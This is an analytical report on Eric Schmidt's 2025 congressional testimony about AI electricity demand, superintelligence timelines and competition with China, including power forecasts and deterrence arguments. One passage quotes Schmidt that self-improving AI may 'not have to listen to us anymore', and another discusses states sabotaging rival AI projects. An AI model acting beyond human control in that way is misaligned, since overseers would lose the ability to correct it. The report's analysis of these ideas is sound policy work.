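# Eric Schmidt's April 2025 Testimony to Congress on AI, Electricity and China

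## The hearing and the argument Schmidt made

On 9 April 2025 Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, asked the House Committee on Energy and Commerce to help the United States build far more electricity supply, from every kind of source and as fast as possible. He argued that AI companies would soon need more power than the country was on course to provide, and that America must not fall behind China in developing superintelligence, or AI that is more intelligent than humans. He thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade. He told the committee that the prospect of China getting it first worried him much more than the future of Taiwan.

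### How the hearing came about

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, got the idea for the hearing when he heard Schmidt present *Genesis*, a book Schmidt wrote with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, at the Library of Congress. Guthrie thought all of Congress should hear the presentation, according to his account at the start of the committee's official transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He added that reading the book had given him a direction for his chairmanship, and he ranked winning the AI contest with China as high as keeping the dollar the world's reserve currency.

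The committee normally takes up such matters in subcommittee, but Guthrie convened the full committee because AI touched everything it oversees, from energy and telecommunications to privacy and health care. Late in the day, after Schmidt had corrected a Republican on renewable power and criticized the Trump administration's research cuts, Guthrie explained again why he had invited him. He said he had wanted a witness who would tell members what they needed to hear, rather than a Republican witness who would tell them what they wanted to hear.

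The hearing ran from 10:04 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. Each witness had five minutes for an opening statement, and then 45 members took turns of about five minutes each to ask questions. Schmidt had a fixed time to leave but stayed until the last member had finished. Three other witnesses sat beside him:

- Manish Bhatia, executive vice president for global operations at Micron, the only American maker of memory chips, spoke for manufacturers that need steady and affordable power.
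- David Turk, deputy secretary of energy under President Biden and by then a fellow at Columbia University, wanted Congress to keep its tax credits, grants and loans for new power.
- Alexandr Wang, founder and at the time chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, argued that the United States also had to compete with China on data.

### Schmidt's roles and financial interests

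Schmidt testified as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he founded in 2021 to strengthen America's long-term position in AI. As he explained in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), it continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and he chaired. Two of his written proposals came directly from these bodies.

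Schmidt stayed at Google well after his ten years as chief executive. Blum (2026), in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*, reports that he was executive chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, through 2017, and a technical adviser until 2020. He had built data centers himself, but he told a congressman from Ohio that the ones now going up in that state were ten times larger than any of his. He was more modest about his knowledge of the power industry. He told one member that he did not understand grid operators as well as the member did, and another that he was not expert enough to say when coal plants should close if no gas plant was ready to replace them.

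Schmidt also disclosed his financial interests in energy when Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about Commonwealth Fusion, a company in her district that is trying to generate power by fusion, the process that powers the sun. He replied that he had invested in it and that he also chaired a competitor on the West Coast. He did not name the competitor, but it was probably Pacific Fusion. ImpactAlpha's *Pacific Fusion bursts out of stealth mode with $900 million* reports that the company is based in Fremont, California, and that Schmidt is one of its investors. Pacific Fusion's *Our mission* page lists him as a board member, but not as chairman.

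These holdings are most relevant to his request that the government make fusion a national priority. They do less to explain his main request, because Schmidt told the committee that fusion would come too late to meet the need he described, with demonstrations around 2030 and abundant supply only between 2040 and 2045.

Since then he has gone into the business of powering AI directly. On 17 December 2025 a large Texas landowner announced a deal with Bolt Data & Energy, a company that Schmidt co-founded and chairs. Bolt had raised $150 million, according to Texas Pacific Land's *Bolt and TPL Announce Strategic Agreement to Pursue Data Center Development*, and $50 million of it came from the landowner itself. Bolt means to build data centers in West Texas together with the plants that power them. It plans to start with natural gas, reach 1 gigawatt, and grow to 10 gigawatts as it adds wind,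 solar, batteries and eventually nuclear power. (A gigawatt is a rate of supplying or using electricity, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour is an amount of electricity, and one gigawatt running all year gives 8.76 of them.)

Schmidt's pitch for Bolt closely resembles his testimony. He told Blum that energy is the main constraint on scaling AI and that solving the problem will keep America competitive. But Bolt plans to build power plants beside its own data centers. At the hearing, Schmidt said a company could do this to get around the wait for a grid connection, but that it was "not particularly efficient". Neither Blum nor Texas Pacific Land gives a founding date for Bolt, so it is unclear whether Schmidt already had the company in mind in April 2025. In January 2026, Bolt was still looking for its first big customer, and Texas Pacific Land's chief executive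 hoped construction would start within a couple of years.

In his written testimony, Schmidt asks for significant federal investment in space infrastructure and for policies that help commercial space companies. He is executive chairman and chief executive of one such company, Relativity Space, according to the Broad Institute's short biography, *Eric E. Schmidt*.

### The argument, premise by premise

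Schmidt made his argument across his opening speech, his written testimony and his quick answers to members, which contain some of the most important parts. When put in order, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Better AI needs much more compute, and therefore much more electricity. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and it depends on both chips and electricity. Schmidt told Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, that the industry was moving from chatbots, which turn language into more language, to reasoning systems that go back and forth through thousands of steps. In writing he put the future energy need of computation at potentially 100 times today's.

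2. The United States is not building supply fast enough. Schmidt said that it takes 18 years on average to put new power transmission in place. Developers who have the money and can build a power plant still wait years for permission to connect it to the grid.

3. Superintelligence could come within a decade. Before that, computers would reach human-level intelligence, which some people expected in three to four years. The written testimony has the usual name for this stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and defines it as AI with human-level cognitive abilities. Schmidt's idea of superintelligence was not quite fixed. In the speech he described it as intelligence higher than that of humans; a few minutes later, answering Guthrie, he spoke of a partner smarter than a whole group of people.

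4. Whoever has superintelligence first gains power that others cannot match. Schmidt explained this to Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, with two competitors, one of them six months ahead. Six months sounds like little. But if progress is nearly vertical, he said, the one behind can hardly ever catch up. His examples of what the leader could do were military: cyberattacks through flaws that nobody has seen before, and swarms of drones whose maneuvers nobody can anticipate.

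5. China is close behind and has ample electricity. Schmidt pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose model he judged to be on a par with some of the best. He also told Weber that China has very large power supplies and does not have America's power problem.

Therefore the United States should expand every energy source now.

Schmidt treated a power shortage as a national security problem, and cared so much about speed, because he thought that reaching superintelligence second might be irreversible. Without the claims about superintelligence, a shortage is an economic problem that makes computing more expensive and slows growth. He asked for energy "in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever", and at various points named natural gas, wind, solar, enhanced geothermal, fission (especially small reactors) and fusion.

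Guthrie asked him how this fitted with climate change, which Schmidt accepted as real. He answered that AI would help people discover new materials and energy sources, so the country should build with what it has today and expect a much cleaner and more efficient system later.

Committee members often asked about the energy mix in terms of baseload and dispatchable power. Baseload power runs steadily around the clock. Dispatchable power is power that operators can turn up or down on demand, such as that from gas plants or stored energy. Several Republicans thought the need for both ruled out a large role for wind and solar, but Schmidt thought batteries could largely meet it.

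Schmidt called energy his most important request. He also wanted more immigration of highly skilled people, because a small number of mathematicians and scientists do much of the hardest work in AI. And he wanted light regulation aimed at cyber and biological threats.

### The speech and the written testimony

Schmidt's main argument in both his five-minute speech and his written testimony is that AI leadership depends on energy and that China is a serious rival in both fields. He also mentions single data centers of up to 10 gigawatts in each. The two differ a good deal in emphasis, however, and the speech goes much further on superintelligence.

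In his written testimony, Schmidt gave no date for human-level AI and called its exact arrival difficult to predict. He used the word "superintelligent" once, to describe future mathematical tools. He warned that China could alter the global balance of power by reaching its stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which would let it set technical standards and dominate key industries. He gave the ten-year estimate and described a lead that nobody can close only in his spoken remarks. Premises 3 and 4 therefore rest mostly on those remarks, which he made under a time limit and without supporting evidence.

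Schmidt discussed policy more fully in his written testimony. His main institutional proposal was a Technology Competitiveness Council, a small White House body ideally led by the vice president. The council would identify the most important emerging technologies, draw up a national plan for each, coordinate the federal agencies, and stay in constant contact with the heads of private companies. Schmidt wanted it to have enough authority to cut through bureaucracy. He cited the Space Force as a precedent, which grew out of a strategy process led by the vice president's office during the first Trump administration. The AI commission had recommended such a council in 2021, and he complained that four years later the government still had nobody doing the job.

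Schmidt asked for a national fusion strategy with its own leadership, partnerships between government and industry, and targeted investment. The Special Competitive Studies Project had already recommended making fusion a national priority. He treated it as a long-term bet alongside more immediate work on new high-capacity transmission lines, technology that gets more out of the existing grid, long-duration storage and stronger defenses against cyberattack. The eventual aim was energy so abundant that it would be nearly free for Americans and available for export. He suggested that cheap power could offset the high cost of American labor and keep AI companies in the country.

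Schmidt also argued for open-source AI, which developers release for others to inspect and build on. He acknowledged the worry that China exploits Western open models, but thought the West would fall behind if its systems were too closed. He proposed federal support for open development, together with safeguards. In the speech, he mentioned open source only as an area where China is partly in the lead.

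The speech also differs from the written testimony in its tone towards China. In the written testimony, Schmidt discusses competition but also calls for talks on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He doesn't mention these talks in the speech.

The speech is more exact about electricity, though, because it alone includes forecasts of how many more gigawatts American data centers would need by 2027 and by 2030. Schmidt called them the estimate he found most likely but did not say whose estimate it was.

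## How much electricity AI would need

Schmidt told the committee that American data centers would need an additional 29 GW of power by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030". The total increase by 2030 is 67 GW if that figure includes the first 29, and 96 GW if it doesn't. He probably meant 96, because he later told Ocasio-Cortez that the country would need about 90 GW within three to five years. He called that amount "insane, in terms of a build". It is roughly the combined output of all nuclear plants in the United States.

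The source of these numbers is still unknown. The committee entered another forecast into the hearing record, a report by McGeady (2025) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. McGeady expected American AI data centers to grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW by 2030. That is an increase of 80 GW for AI alone, so Schmidt's figure for all data centers was not unusually high for the time.

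Schmidt also told the committee that people were planning 10 GW data centers. In his written testimony, he mentioned only discussions of sites that would need 1 to 5 GW, "even up to 10". A 10 GW site running all year would use about 88 TWh, or 2 percent of the electricity the United States generates. It would also exceed all the data center capacity the country added in 2025, which was 8.5 GW according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

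Later forecasts for single sites were smaller. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic expected training a leading model in 2028 to take a 5 GW data center. S&P Global reported an estimate of 2 GW or more by 2030 for Meta's planned site in Louisiana. Bolt, the company Schmidt chairs, still hopes to reach 10 GW.

### The 99 percent line

According to the official record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Schmidt also said that many people expected the industry's share of electricity to go "from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation". News outlets, including Futurism, repeated the line. The 99 percent figure can't be right, because the gigawatt figures Schmidt himself gave imply a smaller share.

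Supplying an extra 96 GW all year would take about 841 TWh of electricity. American power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, not counting small rooftop solar, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). The extra demand would equal 19 percent of that total.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers already used about 192 TWh in 2024. Adding that to the new demand, and adding the new supply to total generation, gives nearly the same answer, a share just under 20 percent. Data centers would have to draw 500 GW around the clock to use 99 percent of what the country generated in 2025.

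Schmidt may have said "9 percent" rather than the "99 percent" in the official record. Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, said later in the hearing that data centers could consume upwards of 9 percent of the country's electricity in about 2030. The official record also contains at least one similar mishearing. In it, Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, credits Schmidt's testimony with a call for "small grid capabilities", where the testimony has "smart grid". But the separate version that Iyer (2025) published in *Transcript* two days after the hearing also has "99 percent". Perhaps both transcribers misheard Schmidt, or he misspoke. Only the audio could settle the point, and Iyer advises readers to check it before quoting.

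Schmidt's written claim that computation could need 100 times more energy is harder to test, because he gave no date or starting point. If he meant American data centers, 100 times their use in 2024 would be 19,200 TWh, more than four times all the electricity the country generates.

### Other forecasts at the hearing

Turk relied on an earlier edition of the Berkeley Lab study, which he considered the best available. It found that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

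Bhatia gave a larger figure, saying that American electricity demand could rise by 128 GW in five years, but this covers all customers, not only data centers. *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* cites the same figure and lists new factories, chip plants, electric vehicles and electric heating among the causes. Two years earlier, the equivalent five-year forecast was 23 GW.

If Schmidt was right about 96 GW, data centers would account for three quarters of Bhatia's total. Other forecasters give them a smaller share. The Energy Department later estimated that the country would need 100 GW of new generation in five years, half of it for data centers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Could Break the Power Grid, Energy Dept Warns*. Smith and colleagues attribute a third of the growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

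### Why the forecasts differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a figure in gigawatts refers to the size of data centers' grid connections or to their average use. Operators request connections large enough for a data center's maximum demand, plus a margin for safety and maintenance, but average use is far lower. Smith and colleagues put it at around 50 percent of the connection, although they warn that few good records exist. Goldman Sachs assumes that data centers use 70 percent of their capacity. If 96 GW is constant use, it amounts to 841 TWh a year, but if it is the size of the connections and average use is 50 percent, the total is about 420 TWh. Schmidt did not say which he meant.

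Mixing average use with capacity can double the apparent growth in electricity demand. In McGeady's table, Berkeley Lab's estimate for American data centers rises from 20 GW in 2023 to between 74 and 132 GW in 2028. The 2023 figure appears to be average use, and the 2028 figures the capacity needed if data centers use half of it. Measured consistently, average use would rise to between 37 and 66 GW, which fits the percentages Turk gave. That is still very fast growth, but the multiple is half what the table suggests.

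Forecasters must also estimate how many announced projects will be built. Developers often apply for power in several regions and then build only on the best site, so a utility that adds up its applications will count some data centers that won't be built there. Goldman Sachs found that only 72 percent of the data centers scheduled to open within a year had opened on time. It expects roughly half of the capacity scheduled for the next two years to open on time.

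Texas may be an example of this problem. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told the hearing that the state's grid operator expected peak demand to grow from about 80 or 85 GW to 150 GW within four to five years. That increase of about 65 to 70 GW would be more than half of the 128 GW that Bhatia gave for the entire country.

Efficiency is the hardest part of AI's electricity demand to predict. Bhatia said that a new generation of memory chips arrives every 18 to 24 months and does the same work with less power. Ocasio-Cortez said that natural gas prices fell 8 percent after DeepSeek announced a model that used 50 to 75 percent less energy. But companies can use the saved energy for more computing, and Schmidt expected reasoning systems to need much more computing.

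According to Smith and colleagues, recent forecasts of how many AI chips will ship in 2030 are up to 50 percent lower than earlier ones, but expected revenue has risen because each chip is more powerful and more expensive. Electricity use also depends on how hard the chips work. The researchers' main forecast assumes that in 2030, servers answering users' requests run at 20 percent of their computing capability and idle servers draw 20 percent of their maximum power. Raising both figures to 30 percent increases the forecast for electricity used by all data centers by a fifth.

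### Demand in 2026

Nobody meters all American data centers together, so even their current electricity use is an estimate. Smith and colleagues calculate it from chip and server shipments and the power each machine draws. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of American electricity use, at the low end of what the earlier edition had forecast for that year. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* puts the current share at roughly 4.5 percent.

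Other analysts estimate much higher use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh for 2025, nearly twice the Berkeley figure for 2024, and one year's growth can't explain the difference. Forecasts in gigawatts also differ. Goldman Sachs expects nationwide demand of 41 GW in 2026, while the forecasts in S&P Global (2026) for only six states add up to 44.6 GW, led by Virginia with 16.6 GW and Texas with 13.5 GW.

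Most forecasts for 2030 have gone up since the hearing. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, now expects about 60 percent more data center demand than it did two years ago, because of what companies have announced since. The table compares the main forecasts with two readings of Schmidt's 96 GW, both of which add the 192 TWh of existing use.

| Forecast for all US data centers in 2030 | TWh a year | Average GW |
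|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, if the 96 GW is constant use | 1,033 | 118 |
| Schmidt, if data centers use half of the 96 GW | 612 | 70 |
| Smith and colleagues, main forecast | 649 | 74 |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | 521 to 843 | 59 to 96 |
| S&P Global | 728 | 83 |
| EPRI | 390 to 800 | 45 to 91 |
| International Energy Agency (2025) | 430 | 49 |

Schmidt's 96 GW is above every forecast in the table if he meant constant use, but close to the middle if he meant the size of the connections. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will need 148 GW of connections by 2030, an increase of about 104 GW from 2024, which is slightly more than Schmidt's figure. Their main forecast is that data centers will use 11.8 percent of American electricity that year, so Allen's 9 percent now looks low.

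### Is the 2027 figure on course?

According to Goldman Sachs, companies opened 8.5 GW of data center capacity in 2025 and 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of 10.7 GW. If they continue at that quarter's pace, the total will reach 26 GW by the end of 2027, just short of Schmidt's 29 GW. Goldman Sachs expects them to go much faster, adding 11.5 GW in the rest of 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. If Schmidt meant the end of 2027, his figure is on course and may prove too low. If he meant the start of that year, his figure was too high, since Goldman's forecast implies a total of about 22 GW by then.

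Schmidt's figure is less certain as a forecast of the power data centers will actually draw. At 70 percent use, they would need about 41 GW of new capacity to draw an extra 29 GW, so companies would have to build at twice the pace of early 2026 until the end of 2027. Goldman Sachs expects them to do so, with demand rising from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. In the Berkeley researchers' main forecast, average use rises by 31 GW between 2024 and 2028, which would reach Schmidt's figure about a year late.

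The federal outlook for generation also gives some reason to doubt the Goldman Sachs forecast. Renewables Now's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* reports that the EIA expects the power sector to generate 163 TWh more in 2027 than in 2025. That is enough for about 19 GW of constant use, but Goldman Sachs forecasts that data centers alone will add 35 GW. Both forecasts can be right only if much of the new demand arrives late in 2027, if data centers generate a lot of their own power, or if other customers use less.

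There is less evidence that a lack of power delays projects. An industry executive told ENR, a construction magazine, that some projects had broken ground and then slowed "due to energy constraints". But Goldman Sachs names shortages of labor and supplies as the most common causes of delay. Developers also look for available power when they choose a site, so they may respond to a local shortage by building elsewhere.

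That gets harder as more regions run short. Goldman Sachs expects data centers to account for 8.5 percent of the country's summer peak demand in 2027, up from 4.1 percent in 2025. Texas and Georgia have enough new power plants on the way to absorb most of the growth, but the Mid-Atlantic, the Northwest and the middle of the country do not, and may eventually have to turn some data centers away. Schmidt's second premise, that America is not building supply fast enough, is more convincing for those last three regions than for the country as a whole.

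### American and Chinese power supply

American electricity generation barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, but it has started to rise again. Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 2.8 percent in 2025, or about 120 TWh. The additional electricity could run nearly 14 GW of data centers constantly if no other customer needed any of it.

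Schmidt told Weber that China did not have America's power problem, and China is building far more capacity. The United States added 30 GW of solar capacity in 2024 and planned another 32 GW for 2025, according to Turk. Chinese government statistics show about 277 GW of new solar in 2024, roughly nine times the American figure for that year, and about 430 GW of new capacity of all kinds. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, mentioned a further 94.5 GW of new Chinese power from what the official record calls "cogeneration", though he probably said "coal generation".

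These numbers somewhat exaggerate the difference. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a gigawatt of solar supplies much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of nuclear power. Most of China's new supply also goes to factories, homes and vehicles, and capacity figures don't show how much is left for AI. But China adds more than 400 GW in a year, so it could meet all of Schmidt's 96 GW with a small part of its normal construction. The United States would need about three years to build that much solar at its 2025 rate even if the plants ran constantly, and several times as long in practice.

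## Self-improving AI and the race with China

Schmidt worried about China's large power supply because he expected AI systems that could improve themselves using little besides electricity. His written testimony described "recursive self-learning", in which a system generates data, trains on it and repeats, "relying only on electricity to advance". AI companies have mostly trained their models on text and images that people produced, but a model that made its own training material would no longer depend on human work for it.

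### Why mathematics and programming would come first

Schmidt expected this to happen first in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results itself, whereas a biologist has to wait for an experiment. In mathematics, a system can propose proofs, run a program that checks every step, and train on the proofs that pass before it tries harder problems. In programming, it can write code for a defined objective, run it, and revise it until it works. Without these checks, a system training on its own answers would learn its mistakes as well as its correct results.

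He then went much further, suggesting that companies could combine such mathematical tools with language models and that the combination could lead to discoveries in physics and economics. But physicists and economists need observations as well as proofs, and he didn't explain where the observations would come from. His reason for putting biology later also applies to much of physics.

Recursive self-learning is also narrower than recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. A system could become excellent at mathematics by training on its own proofs without helping to design its successor. Schmidt's claim that progress could become nearly vertical depends on recursive self-improvement, but he used neither term when speaking at the hearing. The closest he came was telling Ocasio-Cortez that reasoning systems "discover new things".

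He was more explicit in a talk at a summit on AI and biotechnology that his own nonprofit helped to host. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025) places the talk in the same week as the hearing. According to Benzinga, Schmidt said that by 2027 AI could be writing 20 percent of the research code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he called this recursive self-improvement. The page *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* has an extract from what seems to be the same talk. In it he says that self-improving computers are learning to plan and "don't have to listen to us anymore", and that getting there will take an enormous amount of power. He told the committee about the power and the vertical progress, but only his written testimony addressed how one would lead to the other.

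### Schmidt's dates

Schmidt told the committee that the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students within a year. He said that human-level AI was three to four years away by some estimates, and that superintelligence "could" arrive within a decade. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) quotes him as saying "Superintelligence is coming", but that sentence isn't in the official record.

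Schmidt gave other audiences earlier dates, usually as the view of what he calls the San Francisco consensus, a set of beliefs common among people building AI. In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he lists those beliefs: ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, superintelligence may emerge within two to five years, and the benefits will be unprecedented. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* shows that he had discussed the idea in an earlier talk at Harvard. At the summit in April 2025, he put the consensus date for superintelligence at six years away. By July, according to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, he said many builders expected AI to transform the world in about three years, while he expected it to take about six. These dates are hard to compare because the milestone changes from talk to talk, but his forecast to Congress was one of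 his most cautious.

The forecast about mathematicians has come true and now looks too modest. In July 2025 Schmidt put Google's mathematics model at the 90th percentile of graduate students, according to *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025). In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

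Schmidt was also right about the importance of checking. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. At the summit, Schmidt had named Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, as the kind of tool that would make AI mathematicians possible.

Schmidt predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence in 2035, so it is too early to judge either prediction.

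### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Schmidt's reasoning also predicts the fastest progress on well-specified tasks, because a computer can check the answers. The estimate is weaker evidence of faster progress on work that is hard to score.

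Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Schmidt's written testimony, by contrast, described AI that would identify, write and improve the code it needed "all without human intervention".

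The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). A lot may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term for any help that AI gives researchers. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements.

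In a December 2025 talk, Schmidt said of self-improving AI, "This is not true today," but he expected it within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that AI may be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously.

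### What a six-month lead is worth

Schmidt claimed that a competitor can hardly make up a six-month lag if "the slope of innovation is near vertical". He had started to call the situation "dynamically unstable" when Weber cut in.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. If we simplify capability to a single number that doubles every *d* months, a leader six months ahead is 2^(6/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

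| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled human would take, and counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a competitor six months behind would manage about eight and a half hours. That is a large advantage for the leader, but far less than 64 times.

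A follower could still close even a 64-fold lead. As long as the doubling time stays the same, the follower reaches the leader's current level six months later, and the ratio between them doesn't grow. The follower keeps falling further behind only if the leader's progress keeps accelerating, as it might if better AI did better research.

Suppose AI capability doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. A leader six months ahead starts out twice as capable as the follower. Less than six months later, the leader has doubled its capability four more times and the follower hasn't finished its first doubling, so the leader is more than 16 times as capable. Schmidt's argument depends on this kind of growth. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled could be the start of it or a one-time increase.

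The electricity supply may also stop progress from becoming vertical. If AI needs only electricity to advance, it can't advance much faster than companies can supply electricity, and Schmidt's main complaint was that new supply takes years. He could reply that AI will learn to do more with the same power, but then the race would depend less on building power plants.

A leader could also use those six months to stop its rival, for example by disabling the rival's data centers with the cyberattacks that Schmidt described. The lead might then be permanent even if progress was steady. Schmidt didn't make this argument explicitly to Weber, and it depends on what the leader would be willing to do as well as on technology.

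### How fast the leader's methods spread

Schmidt also assumes in his example that the follower has to discover everything for itself. DeepSeek, which he cited himself, suggests otherwise, because it had matched some of the best models when nobody expected it to. The day before Schmidt testified, Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, went further and told a House subcommittee that China had caught up.

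Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, asked Schmidt about Chinese companies misusing American AI services. Schmidt explained distillation, in which a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on its answers. He said there was "lots of evidence" that the Chinese had done this, then added that "we don't really know", and admitted that the industry had found no way to deal with it. In June 2025, a member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the same charge against DeepSeek (U.S. Congress, 2025). Dmitri Alperovitch told that committee the following year that China was acquiring American AI technology by legal and illicit means (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026).

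Wang gave the committee another reason to doubt that a lead would last. He said that most of the best algorithms were American, but that China had replicated them so quickly that it was no longer clear the United States was ahead.

Schmidt's answer to Bilirakis was "more offense, not more defense", meaning that America should invest to stay ahead. That may preserve its lead, but a rival could still close a lead that depends on continued investment.

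The best reply on Schmidt's behalf is that companies can keep their most advanced work secret. A rival can't distill a model it has no access to, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. If AI does more of the research inside a few companies, outsiders may learn less from what those companies release. But in December 2026, after 20 months of very rapid progress, the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the best American ones.

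### Does electricity decide the race?

Wang (2025), in *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, judged that the United States led on compute, China led on data, and the two were tied on algorithms. He predicted that the country that won on data would almost certainly win the race. Wang's company sold data, and his evidence was mostly about Chinese spending and government programs, such as seven centers for labeling data. If China's lead on data were as large and decisive as he said, its models would probably be ahead by now.

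The scorecard doesn't list electricity separately because Wang counted it as part of compute. China has plenty of electricity, as Schmidt said, but it is behind on compute because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips, even though they have the power to run more chips. Chhabra (2025) told senators in December 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lagged only on compute. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate the following June, also described compute as America's advantage.

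The US has tightened its export controls since the hearing. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply these companies with significant computing power (Morrison Foerster, November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). If Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, lost this access entirely, it would expect to wait a year or more between major models, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

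So electricity matters to the race mainly because America needs it to use its advantage in chips. That supports Schmidt's request for more power plants, but it also means China's power supply is much less of a threat while the chip controls work. Wang warned that the controls might work only "for the time being", because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were quickly catching up. If they catch up, China's abundant electricity will matter as much as Schmidt said.

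Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips and power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company with a sixth of its rival's compute could match the rival's current model in a year, provided it learned the same methods.

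A country therefore can't secure the lead by building power plants alone. Compute still matters, though. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to find better algorithms.

### The case against racing

Five weeks before the hearing, Schmidt and Wang had themselves warned about the dangers of a race in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The paper argues against a government crash program to build superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reports their warning that such a program could backfire.

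They argue that a country can't expect its rivals to do nothing. If one state seems close to superintelligence, the others will fear that it will dominate them or lose control of what it builds. Those states would therefore try to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking the data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Schmidt and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will deter every state from a bid for dominance.

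At the hearing, Schmidt said it was "crucial that America get there first", and neither he nor Wang mentioned that trying to do so might provoke an attack. Wang did warn that an adversary could take down the grid and interrupt AI training, but he presented this as a reason to protect the grid. The paper doesn't oppose competition and recommends that America strengthen its own AI industry, so building more power plants is compatible with it. The six-month argument is harder to reconcile with the paper, because if second place really is permanent, a country six months behind has a strong reason to attack before the six months are up.

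Supporters of racing can reply that this kind of deterrence is unreliable. A government has to know how close its rival is, and that gets harder if most progress comes from better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite pictures of data centers. They can also argue that American restraint is useless unless China also holds back. Wang told the committee that if the United States fell behind, AI would let China and other authoritarian regimes "effectively take over the world".

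Another objection is that a race leaves too little time for safety. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told Congress on behalf of Anthropic that winning was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". A country with a comfortable lead could slow down to be more careful. But Schmidt's argument implies that every month of the lead is valuable, which gives the leader little reason to do so.

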